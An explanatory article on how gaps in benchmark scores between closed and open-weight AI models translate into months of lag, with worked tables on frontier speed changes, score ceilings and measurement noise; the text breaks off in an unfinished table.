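# Converting AI benchmark score gaps into months of lag when the frontier's speed changes

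## What a score gap and a time lag measure

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers it learns in training, also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets people use the model only through an interface it controls. For most of the time since 2023, the best closed model has scored higher on tests than the best open-weight one. People who follow the field express this gap either in points, as the difference between the two scores, or in months, as the time by which open-weight models trail.

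The number of months that a score gap represents depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about 7 points on its capability index. Epoch AI later estimated that the best closed models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. A 7-point gap equals 10.5 months of progress at the earlier rate and 5.6 months at the later one.

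### A frontier that climbs in steps

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The meaning of one point depends on the benchmark. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses two scores whose points can't sensibly be added together. One is the average success rate on 70 short hacking exercises, ranging in difficulty from novice to expert. The other is the number of steps a model completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

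The 7 points above are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, with no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025), so only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

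The closed frontier on a given date is the best score reached by any closed model released by then. It stays flat until a new model beats the record, then jumps to that model's score. The jumps vary widely in size and spacing. In the ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 held the record for almost a year from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point. OpenAI's o1 raised the frontier by 6 points in December 2024, and GPT-5 Pro raised it by 0.3 the following October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, did not raise it because they scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 from June.

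That definition counts only released models. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons among others. The staircase can therefore sit below the scores of those labs' best in-house models, and any distance measured from it is then too small.

Open-weight models have a staircase of their own, which follows the same rule. (Downloadable does not mean free of conditions. Epoch's records list Llama 3.1-405B under a restricted-use licence and Mistral Large 2 under a non-commercial one, and both count as open-weight.) With two staircases on one chart, there are two natural distances between them:

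- The **score gap** is the vertical distance: the difference in score between the closed frontier and the best open-weight model on one date.
- The **time lag** is the horizontal distance: the time between the date on which the closed frontier reached a given score and the date on which open-weight models reached it.

### Reading both distances off one table

The table lists six invented releases. A, B, C and D are closed models, and P and Q are open-weight. Times are in months after A's release. The last column gives the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the closed frontier was at the best open-weight model's current score.

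| Month | Release | Score | Closed frontier | Best open-weight | Score gap (points) | Backward-looking lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A (closed) | 100 | 100 | none | – | – |
| 4 | B (closed) | 106 | 106 | none | – | – |
| 6 | P (open) | 103 | 106 | 103 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | C (closed) | 112 | 112 | 103 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | Q (open) | 108 | 112 | 108 | 4 | 3 |
| 14 | D (closed) | 120 | 120 | 108 | 12 | 5 |

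In month 6, P scores 103 and the closed frontier is at 106, so the gap is 3 points. The closed frontier passed 103 in month 4, when B replaced A, so the lag is 2 months.

In month 9 a company releases C, and the gap triples that day, from 3 points to 9. The lag stays at 5 months, because P still scores 103 and the closed frontier passed 103 in month 4. The lag would be the same if C had scored 200 instead of 112. It grows only as time passes, by one day each day, and reaches 8 months by the end of month 11 without any further release of either kind. Then Q comes out with 108. The closed frontier passed 108 in month 9, so the lag immediately falls to 3 months.

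Plotted over time, the score gap is flat except for jumps up when the best closed score improves and down when the best open-weight score improves. The backward-looking lag climbs steadily and drops only when a better open-weight model appears. If the best open-weight model is level with the closed frontier, however, the lag stays at zero until the next closed record, then starts to climb.

This happened in 2024. That summer, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the 2-point gap between their Epoch scores was within the noise. When OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September, the gap grew overnight to almost 9 points. A lag counted day by day would have gone from zero to one day.

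The table also shows the puzzle from the start of this section. Just before Q comes out, open-weight models are 9 points, or 8 months, behind the closed frontier. When D comes out in month 14, they are 12 points, or 5 months, behind. They have fallen 3 points further behind but made up 3 months. Both measurements are correct, because the closed frontier took 8 months to climb 9 points above P's score after passing it, but only 5 months to climb 12 points above Q's.

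The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier, and it can differ greatly from the backward-looking lag described so far. In month 6 the closed frontier is at 106, and the first open-weight model to reach that score is Q, in month 12. The forward-looking lag in month 6 is 6 months, three times the backward-looking lag at that time, though nobody could have known this in month 6. In month 9 the closed frontier is at 112, which no open-weight model has reached when the table ends in month 14, so we know only that the forward-looking lag is more than 5 months. A score like this, which the closed frontier has reached but no open-weight model has, is called an unclosed gap.

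### Two choices the picture leaves open

In this invented example, P's score of 103 falls between two steps of the closed frontier, so the frontier passed it at a single moment. If P had scored exactly 100, its lag in month 6 would be ambiguous, because the closed frontier stood at 100 from month 0 to month 4. The lag could be 6 months, counted from when the frontier reached 100, or 2 months, counted from when it rose above 100.

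Published measures count the lag from different dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online tracker, counts from the earliest date on which any closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score. The May 2026 study by Epoch AI counts from the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model. These dates can be far apart when one model holds the record for a long time, as GPT-4 did for nearly a year. In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months (it scored one point lower, which Epoch attributed to noise). The lag is only a little over two months if counted from the day Claude 3 Opus took the record from GPT-4. The 14-month figure measures how long people waited for a downloadable model of GPT-4's standard, while the two-month figure measures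 how far that model trailed the moving record when it was released.

The other choice is when to measure the lag. The online tracker computes it for each leading open-weight model as of its release date, and AISI also compares release dates. Those dates are the low points of the sawtooth. In the invented table, readings on those dates give 2 months for P and 3 for Q, or 2.5 on average. Epoch's May 2026 study averaged readings from every day in its window, which for months 6 to 14 of the table gives 4.75 months. Epoch's October 2025 study averaged over scores instead of days, using the horizontal distance at every score that both staircases had reached. That gives 4.5 months for scores from 100 to 108. It leaves out scores from 108 to 120 because no open-weight model has reached them, so there is no second date to measure to.

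None of these procedures is a mistake, but they give average lags ranging from two and a half months to nearly five for the same six releases. Two published lags can be safely compared only if both come from the same procedure.

### Who uses months and who uses points

A lag in months is useful to people who have to get something done before a capability spreads. AISI, for example, wants to know how long defenders have to fix their systems while only closed models have a dangerous hacking ability. AISI calls this preparation time, and a score gap in points cannot express it. Defenders need this time before open models catch up because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, monitor how people use them or ban anyone, and users can remove the safeguards.

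Preparation time is a forward-looking lag, but AISI measured a backward-looking one. It found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI's conclusion that defenders have a short window follows if open-weight developers make the next gains as quickly as they made the last ones. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. In the invented table, this is the situation in month 9, just after C's release, when the 5-month lag in the last column is correct but contains no information about C.

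Months are also the usual unit for comparing countries. Epoch AI has put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, which readers can understand without knowing what an ECI point is. Months can be used across tests whose scores have no common unit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives lags in months for general capability, hacking and a test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These lags look comparable, but each depends on how fast closed models were improving on that test.

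A gap in points is more useful than a lag in months to somebody choosing a model today. A company considering running an open-weight model on its own machines needs to know how much worse that model will do the job than a closed one, and whether the saving is worth it. The closed model's release date helps little with either question. Index points help with the first, because Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score. The saving can be considerable. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, using the developers' advertised prices, though what a user pays for an open-weight model depends on who hosts it.

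GLM-5.2 also shows how reading a time lag as a score gap can mislead. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests, as the most popular measure of the distance between open and closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already out and scored 60, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* notes alongside its own lag figures, so GLM-5.2 was also 9 points behind. A reader who saw only the lag could wrongly conclude that the best closed model was only slightly better.

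Lambert argues that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the open-weight models have matched and which they have not. His objection applies to both score gaps and time lags measured on a composite index, because the index has already averaged the capabilities together.

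## How the frontier's speed changes the conversion

Dividing a score gap by the closed frontier's average speed over the period of the lag, in points per month, gives the lag in months. If the frontier has recently sped up or slowed down, using its current speed or its average over many years gives the wrong answer. When the frontier speeds up, open-weight models can fall further behind in points while catching up in months.

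### From points to months

Write F(t) for the closed frontier's score at time t, O(t) for the best open-weight score and G for the score gap:

G = F(t) − O(t)

The backward-looking lag L is the number of months for which:

F(t − L) = O(t)

This equation has exactly one solution if the frontier passed through every score once, without staying at any or skipping any. The real frontier rises in steps, so it stays at some scores and skips others. Joining the steps with sloping lines is enough for the algebra. Epoch AI did this in one version of its analysis of whether AI progress had sped up, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress when the steps aren't joined.

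The frontier must also never fall, or it could pass the same score twice. *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress and the Role of Smoking* (Ebeling and Peters, 2025) sets the same condition in measuring how many years 20 countries trail the best life expectancy on record. AI scores meet this condition automatically because the closed frontier is the highest score any closed model has reached so far.

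Putting the second equation into the first gives G = F(t) − F(t − L). In words, the gap is everything the closed frontier has gained in the last L months. Gain divided by time is average speed, so:

L = G ÷ (the frontier's average rate over the last L months)

*A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) applies a version of this rule to wages by dividing the gap between men's and women's pay by the average yearly rise in men's pay.

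The formula is circular, because one must know L to choose which months to average over. One can instead add up the frontier's gains backwards from today until they equal the gap, then count the months. Ebeling and Peters use an equivalent routine that follows the record's actual path, so it includes both fast and slow periods.

Epoch AI's figures for January to May 2026 allow a rough check of the conversion. The average gap over those months was 8 ECI points, which would take 6.4 months to cover at 15 points a year, the speed Epoch had estimated for the frontier since April 2024. Epoch measured a lag of 6 months when it required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. Its headline figure of 4 months counts a statistical tie as catching up, which in effect gives the open-weight model a few extra points. The 4 months and the 8 points therefore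 measure different distances, so dividing 8 points by 4 months doesn't give the frontier's speed. The result would be 24 points a year, much faster than Epoch's estimate.

The forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the average speed at which open-weight models' scores will rise across it, a speed nobody knows in advance.

### When points and months disagree

A prime marks a speed: F′(t) is the number of points the closed frontier is gaining per month at time t, and O′(t) is the same for open-weight models. The gap changes at the difference between the two speeds:

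dG/dt = F′(t) − O′(t)

For the lag, differentiate both sides of F(t − L) = O(t), remembering that L itself changes over time. That gives F′(t − L) × (1 − dL/dt) = O′(t), which rearranges to:

dL/dt = 1 − O′(t) ÷ F′(t − L)

Changes in the score gap and in the lag depend on the frontier's speed at different dates. The gap widens if open-weight models are improving more slowly than the frontier is today, while the lag grows if they are improving more slowly than the frontier was L months ago, when it had the scores they are reaching now.

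If the frontier's speed was the same on both dates, the gap and the lag always move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if the frontier changed speed between those dates and the open-weight speed lies between the frontier's old and new speeds. The table gives every combination for a frontier whose speed changes between 8 and 15 points a year. It applies as long as the frontier's speed L months ago is still the old speed.

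| Open-weight speed (points a year) | Frontier speeds up from 8 to 15 | Frontier slows down from 15 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Gap widens, lag grows | Gap widens, lag grows |
| Between 8 and 15 | Gap widens, lag shrinks | Gap narrows, lag grows |
| Above 15 | Gap narrows, lag shrinks | Gap narrows, lag shrinks |

The lag formula also produces the sawtooth described in the previous section. When no new open-weight model appears, O′(t) is zero and dL/dt is 1, so the lag grows by one month per month. It can never grow faster, because the best open-weight score never falls.

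### A frontier that speeds up

Suppose the closed frontier has been rising at 8 points a year, reaches a score of 100 in month 0, and rises at 15 points a year from then on. These are roughly the speeds Epoch AI measured before and after April 2024. Open-weight models start 6 points lower, at 94, and rise at 12 points a year (an invented figure) throughout. The initial lag is 6 points divided by 8 points a year, or 9 months.

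The last two columns give the lag one would calculate by dividing the gap by the frontier's new speed or by its old one.

| Month | Closed frontier | Best open-weight | Gap (points) | True lag (months) | Gap ÷ new speed (months) | Gap ÷ old speed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 94 | 6.00 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 101.25 | 95 | 6.25 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 102.50 | 96 | 6.50 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
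| 3 | 103.75 | 97 | 6.75 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 105.00 | 98 | 7.00 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 106.25 | 99 | 7.25 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 107.50 | 100 | 7.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 108.75 | 101 | 7.75 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 110.00 | 102 | 8.00 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| 9 | 111.25 | 103 | 8.25 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 112.50 | 104 | 8.50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| 11 | 113.75 | 105 | 8.75 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.1 |
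| 12 | 115.00 | 106 | 9.00 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13.5 |

The gap widens by a quarter of a point each month and reaches 9 points after a year. The lag falls by half a month each month, to 6 months at month 6. It then grows by a fifth of a month each month, to 7.2 months at the end of the year.

The lag stops shrinking and starts growing in month 6 because open-weight models then reach 100, the score at which the frontier had sped up half a year earlier. Neither kind of model changes speed that month. Open-weight models gain 12 points a year throughout, so they made up time on scores below 100, which the frontier had crossed at 8 points a year, and they lose time on scores above 100, which the frontier crossed at 15.

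This makes the falling lag a poor basis for a forecast. If the speeds hold, the lag in month 18 will be 8.4 months, whereas extending the trend of the first six months would predict that open-weight models catch up with the frontier by then. By month 21 the lag will be back to its initial 9 months, but the score gap will have grown from 6 points to 11.25.

A past acceleration can move the score gap and the lag in opposite directions only until the lag equals the time since the frontier changed speed. Epoch AI dates its acceleration to April 2024, and published lags for 2026 are well under a year, so that point has passed. If the gap and the lag moved in opposite directions in 2026, the cause must be more recent, such as another change of speed or the jumps in scores when new models are released.

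The interval from month 0 to month 6 is both the forward-looking lag in month 0 and the backward-looking lag in month 6, so anyone plotting lags over time has to choose which of the two dates to assign it to. *How far behind are open models?* raises this question about real releases.

### Dividing by the wrong speed

In month 3 the true lag is 7.5 months and the gap is 6.75 points. Dividing the gap by today's speed of 15 points a year gives 5.4 months, which is too short, and dividing it by the old speed of 8 points a year gives 10.1 months, which is too long.

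Counting backwards gives the right answer. The frontier has gained 3.75 of the 6.75 points in the three months since it sped up. It gained the other 3 points before month 0, when it was rising at 8 points a year, and that took 4.5 months. The total lag is therefore 7.5 months, which corresponds to an average speed of 10.8 points a year, although the frontier never moved at that speed.

Dividing the gap by today's speed gives too short a lag because the frontier climbed the older part of the gap more slowly. This error disappears in month 6, once the whole gap dates from after the acceleration. Dividing by the old speed gives the right lag at first, but the estimate gets worse every month, and by the end of the year it is 13.5 months when the true lag is 7.2.

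Dividing by the frontier's average speed over a long period can give the wrong lag even when dividing by its current speed gives the right one. In month 12, the frontier's average speed over the previous two years is 11.5 points a year, because it spent half of that period at 8 and half at 15. Dividing the 9-point gap by that average gives 9.4 months, which is more than two months too long. Fitting one straight line through several years of frontier scores and dividing by its slope causes the same kind of error if the frontier changed speed during those years. In its study of the acceleration, Epoch AI fitted both a single line and a line that could bend once, keeping the bend only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Even with a bent line, dividing the gap by either slope gives the wrong lag if the lag reaches back past the bend.

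### A frontier that slows down

In the reverse case, the frontier has been rising at 15 points a year and slows to 8 in month 0. Open-weight models again rise at 12 points a year and start 9 points behind, a lag of 7.2 months.

| Month | Closed frontier | Best open-weight | Gap (points) | True lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 91 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 102 | 94 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 104 | 97 | 7 | 8.4 |
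| 9 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 108 | 103 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 112 | 109 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 27 | 118 | 118 | 0 | 0.0 |

After six months, open-weight models have closed 2 of the 9 points, but the lag has grown from 7.2 to 8.4 months. The gap is shrinking because they are improving faster than the frontier is now. The lag is growing because they are improving more slowly than the frontier did when it passed the same scores at 15 points a year. The lag peaks at 9 months in month 9, when they reach 100, and then the gap and the lag both fall until open-weight models draw level in month 27. Someone tracking only the lag would think open-weight models were falling further behind for the first nine months, even though the gap was shrinking throughout.

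The errors from using the wrong speed also change direction. In month 6, the true lag is 8.4 months, over which the frontier averaged 10 points a year. Today's speed gives a lag of 10.5 months, which is too long, and the old speed gives 5.6 months, which is too short.

The slowdown is more likely to mislead somebody deciding whether open-weight models are catching up. In the accelerating example, the lag shrinks only temporarily, and if the speeds hold, open-weight models then keep falling further behind in both months and points. In the slowing example, they eventually draw level after a temporary increase in the lag. The gap in points moves in the right long-run direction from the first month in both examples, because its change depends only on the two current speeds. But this makes the gap a better guide to the future than the lag only if those speeds last, and the frontier's speed has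 just changed, so it could change again.

### A follower with a constant lag

The frontier's past speed determines how fast many followers improve. If a developer reproduces each closed model nine months after its release, its scores rise at the rate the frontier's scores rose nine months earlier. Its lag stays at nine months even when the frontier's speed changes, so O(t) = F(t − 9), where O is the developer's score, F is the frontier's score, and t is in months.

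The score gap widens when the frontier accelerates, even if the follower stays nine months behind. At 8 points a year, a nine-month lag equals a gap of 6 points. If the frontier speeds up to 15 points a year, the follower keeps gaining 8 points a year for another nine months, because it is still repeating the frontier's slower period. The gap grows to 7.75 points after three months, 9.5 after six and 11.25 after nine. The follower then speeds up to 15 points a year as well, and the gap stays at 11.25 points for as long as that speed lasts. When the frontier slows down, the gap narrows even though the lag in months is unchanged.

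A widening gap in points does not prove that a follower has become slower at copying. This matters when interpreting the lag in academic papers that test AI models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the best model tested in each of more than 12,000 papers with the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. Most papers give no test date, and for those they assumed 180 days before publication. The gap widened by about 4 ECI points with each year of publication. They did not work out how much of this came from slow publishing, researchers testing cheaper models or other causes.

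An accelerating frontier would have widened the gap somewhat even if researchers' habits hadn't changed, but it can't account for all of the widening. On Gringras and Salahshoor's chart, which compares the papers published each month with that month's frontier, the gap grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026, a factor of 2.9. If the frontier sped up from 8 to 15 points a year, a constant lag would have made the gap grow by a factor of 15/8, or about 1.9. At those speeds, the lag in months must have grown too, by roughly half. That estimate is rough and probably too low, because GPT-4 had raised the frontier in a single jump just before April 2023, so the gap at that date was already large for the number of months involved.

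People also tacitly assume a constant lag when they read a backward-looking lag as a waiting time. Ebeling and Peters put the life expectancy of Irish men in 2019 about 18 years behind their benchmark, the highest life expectancy any of their 20 countries would have had without deaths from smoking. They add that Irish men would need nearly two decades to reach the current record even if they improved at the record's pace. This follows if Irish men repeat the record's last 18 years of gains at the original speed. But they had been improving faster than that, and had cut their lag by 10 years since 2000.

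### Scores that grow exponentially

Some scores grow by a constant factor in each period instead of by a fixed number of points. One is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If the frontier doubles every six months, it goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Measured in hours, the frontier keeps accelerating, so a follower that stays the same number of months behind trails by more and more hours.

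For such scores one works with the ratio between the closed and open-weight scores instead of the difference. If the frontier grows at a constant exponential rate g, then F(t) is e^(gL) times F(t − L), and therefore:

L = ln(F ÷ O) ÷ g

With a doubling time D, the same formula becomes L = D × log₂(F ÷ O), which multiplies the number of doublings between the two scores by the length of one doubling.

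Suppose the best closed model can handle tasks four times as long as the best open-weight model can, a gap of two doublings. If the frontier doubles every 89 days, the lag is 178 days, or about 6 months. If it doubles every 196 days, the same gap is a lag of 392 days, or about 13 months.

Converting doublings into months with a single doubling time also gives the wrong lag if the frontier's speed changed during that period. Suppose a model is two doublings behind, and the doubling time dropped from 196 days to 89 only 100 days ago. The last 100 days account for 1.12 doublings, and the remaining 0.88 took 172 days at the old pace. The lag is therefore 272 days, or about 9 months.

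With exponential growth, a score gap can widen for years while the lag in months shrinks, even without a sudden change in the frontier's growth rate. Suppose the closed frontier starts at 60 minutes and doubles every six months, while open-weight models start at 15 minutes and double every five. The lag starts at 12 months. Ten months later, open-weight models reach 60 minutes and the frontier is at about 190. The lag has fallen to 10 months, but the difference has nearly tripled, from 45 minutes to 130. Open-weight models catch up after 60 months, but the difference in minutes grows for the first 52.

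On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same distance on the chart, the frontier becomes a straight line, and the gap and the lag shrink together for the whole 60 months. The lag is the same on both scales because it depends only on the dates when each kind of model reached a given score. Sicherl pointed out that a lag read directly from the data does not change under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

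For example, a gap can give the same lag whether it is measured in ECI points or task length. At the launch rate of about 5 ECI points per doubling of task length, a fourfold difference in length is worth about 10 points. A frontier rising at 15 points a year takes 8 months to gain 10 points. Its task length doubles every 4 months, so the two doublings in a fourfold difference also take 8 months.

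Rescaling a benchmark's scores can always make the frontier's past progress a straight line over time. The gap would then equal the lag multiplied by a constant. But such a scale would not help a company choose between an open-weight model and a closed one, because its points would measure months of frontier progress whether or not those months had made the models much better at the company's work.

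## What ceilings and measurement error do to the conversion

A score given as a percentage can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and scores bunch together near either limit. The closed frontier then gains fewer points per month even if the models keep improving at a steady pace, and the score gap shrinks even if open-weight models are as many months behind as before.

### The curve between capability and score

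The standard description of this bunching is an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The quantity a(C − D) is measured in logits. Each extra logit multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7, which raises a score of 50% to 73% but a score of 95% only to 98%.

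Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21 per ECI point and WeirdML only 0.08. A model at 140 on the ECI should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. The gap between the models is therefore 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Both gaps represent the same 10 ECI points, or 8 months of lag at a frontier speed of 15 ECI points a year.

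The steeper test also approaches its ceiling sooner. Models go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI within about 13 ECI points, which takes 10 months at that speed. The same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points, or 28 months.

### Fitting many curves at once

No single benchmark covers the whole range from weak models to strong ones, but models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one can link the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then looked for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark steepnesses that together best reproduced the scores. The calculation uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume that capability rises steadily, or at all.

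The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the differences C − D matter. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. That put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On the ECI, these two models are fixed at 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. The choice of unit doesn't affect a lag, because the unit cancels when you divide a gap by the frontier's speed.

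Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives every model except the two anchors a range of plausible capabilities instead of a single best estimate. Because the anchors have no range, each other model's range describes its position relative to them.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true, and they found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models scored below their predictions on GeoBench, which uses images. Still, the predictions explained on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with Human* uses four numbers per model, partly because some tests that people find trivial are hard for AI models. If open-weight models have a different mix of skills from closed ones,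 the gap between them on a one-number scale depends on which benchmarks the scale includes.

The data also don't determine the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve. With a straight line, the score gap between two steadily improving models would stay constant until the better one reached 100%, then shrink to zero. With a logistic curve, the gap would start shrinking much earlier. In both cases it disappears at the ceiling, regardless of the lag.

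### A constant lag with a changing gap

Suppose that capability rises by one logit every six months for both kinds of model, and that open-weight models always trail by six months. (At 15 ECI points a year, this would be a benchmark with a steepness of 0.13, between WeirdML and ARC-AGI.)

| Month | Best closed score (%) | Best open-weight score (%) | Score gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
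| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 12 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| 18 | 50 | 27 | 23 | 6 |
| 24 | 73 | 50 | 23 | 6 |
| 30 | 88 | 73 | 15 | 6 |
| 36 | 95 | 88 | 7 | 6 |
| 42 | 98 | 95 | 3 | 6 |

Open-weight models are exactly six months behind and one logit less capable in every row, but they seem to fall badly behind over the first 18 months and then catch up almost completely over the last 18.

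This is another case of a follower with a constant lag behind a frontier that changes speed, except that here only the speed in points changes. On a logistic curve, that speed is:

points per month = a × score × (1 − score) × capability gained per month

The product score × (1 − score) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. In the example, the frontier gains 4.2 points a month as it passes 50% and 0.6 points a month as it passes 96%.

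A test that is still too hard for every model has the same problem at the bottom of the scale. *DAYJOB* is a benchmark of tax work made by the data company Surge AI. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme. The closed Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best pass rate, at 10.8%. The open-weight GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% of its attempts and Kimi K3 passed none. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 may understate the difference in ability, because Kimi K3 would get 0% whether it fell just short of the pass mark or far below it. Its lag is at least the time since a closed model first passed any attempt, but the score sets no upper limit.

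### What a point of noise costs in months

If noise makes an open-weight model's score too high, the matching date on the closed frontier is too late and the lag comes out too short. For small errors, the size of the mistake is:

error in lag ≈ error in score ÷ F′(t − L)

F′(t − L) is the closed frontier's speed, the slope of its curve, when it passed the score in question. The table applies this to the example. The last two columns are for a test of 100 questions, where the typical error in a score from chance alone is √(score × (1 − score) ÷ 100).

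| Score | Frontier speed (points a month) | Lag error per point of score error (months) | Typical chance error (points) | Resulting lag error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 96% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

One point of error changes the lag estimate by about a quarter of a month at a score of 50% and by about 1.6 months at 96%, more than six times as much. Chance error in the score shrinks near the ceiling, as it does in Epoch AI's noise model, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. But the frontier's speed in points per month shrinks faster, so the lag error from chance is still two and a half times as large at 96% as at 50%. Quadrupling the number of questions would only halve it.

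The approximation fails very close to 100%. In this example, a model whose true score is 99% is 4 months ahead of one at 98%, but if it scores 100% by luck, the curve puts no limit on how capable it might be. Epoch AI therefore treats a score of 100% as 99.9%. It also gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%.

Faulty questions distort the conversion more than chance does because they lower the ceiling without anyone noticing. Suppose the marking scheme is wrong on 10% of the questions, so that even a perfect model scores 90%. A closed model scores 88% and an open-weight one 73%. A curve with a ceiling of 100% puts them one logit apart, or six months in the example. With the true ceiling of 90%, they are 2.3 logits apart, or 14 months. The first estimate is too low because the closed model can gain only 2 more percentage points, not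 the 12 implied by a ceiling of 100%.

Noise also biases the frontier upward, because the record goes to the model with the best combination of ability and luck. If five closed models are equally capable and each score has a typical error of 6 points, the highest score will be about 7 points too high on average. The frontier then seems to reach each score too early, which makes the measured lag too long unless just as many open-weight models are competing for their own record.

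When the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, one point equals 0.8 months anywhere on the scale, so an error of a given size has the same effect on the lag everywhere. The estimates can be imprecise, though. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range equals almost nine months of frontier progress, but the lag is less uncertain than this suggests. If the mix of benchmarks happens to favor every recent model, it raises the scores of Kimi K2.6 and its closed rivals together. Epoch AI allowed for this by randomly resampling its whole set of benchmark scores many times and comparing the models within each sample, so that shared errors largely cancel.

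Redrawing scores doesn't remove errors that favour one side. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively, which would make the measured gap too small. Ho and colleagues tested for such tuning across all developers by comparing benchmarks that the leading labs report with those they don't. Models scored 0.12 of the original units higher on the reported benchmarks, about two months of progress at the speed since April 2024. This is weak evidence of tuning, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. The test also did not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

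### Why crossing dates survive stretching

These curves matter only when converting points into months. They don't affect a lag measured directly from the dates when the leader and follower reached the same score. As Sicherl pointed out, that lag stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order.

If h is any function that always gives a higher output for a higher score, then F(t − L) = O(t) exactly when h(F(t − L)) = h(O(t)). The same L solves both equations, so rescaling the scores with h doesn't change the lag. It does generally change the score gap, from F − O to h(F) − h(O).

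The proof applies to a single test with fixed questions. For an average of several tests, it holds if we stretch the finished average, but not if we stretch one test before averaging. The next table shows scores for four invented models, three closed and one open-weight, on an easy test X and a hard test Y.

| Release | Month | Test X | Test Y | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% X and 20% Y |
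|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 0 | 80 | 10 | 45 | 66.0 |
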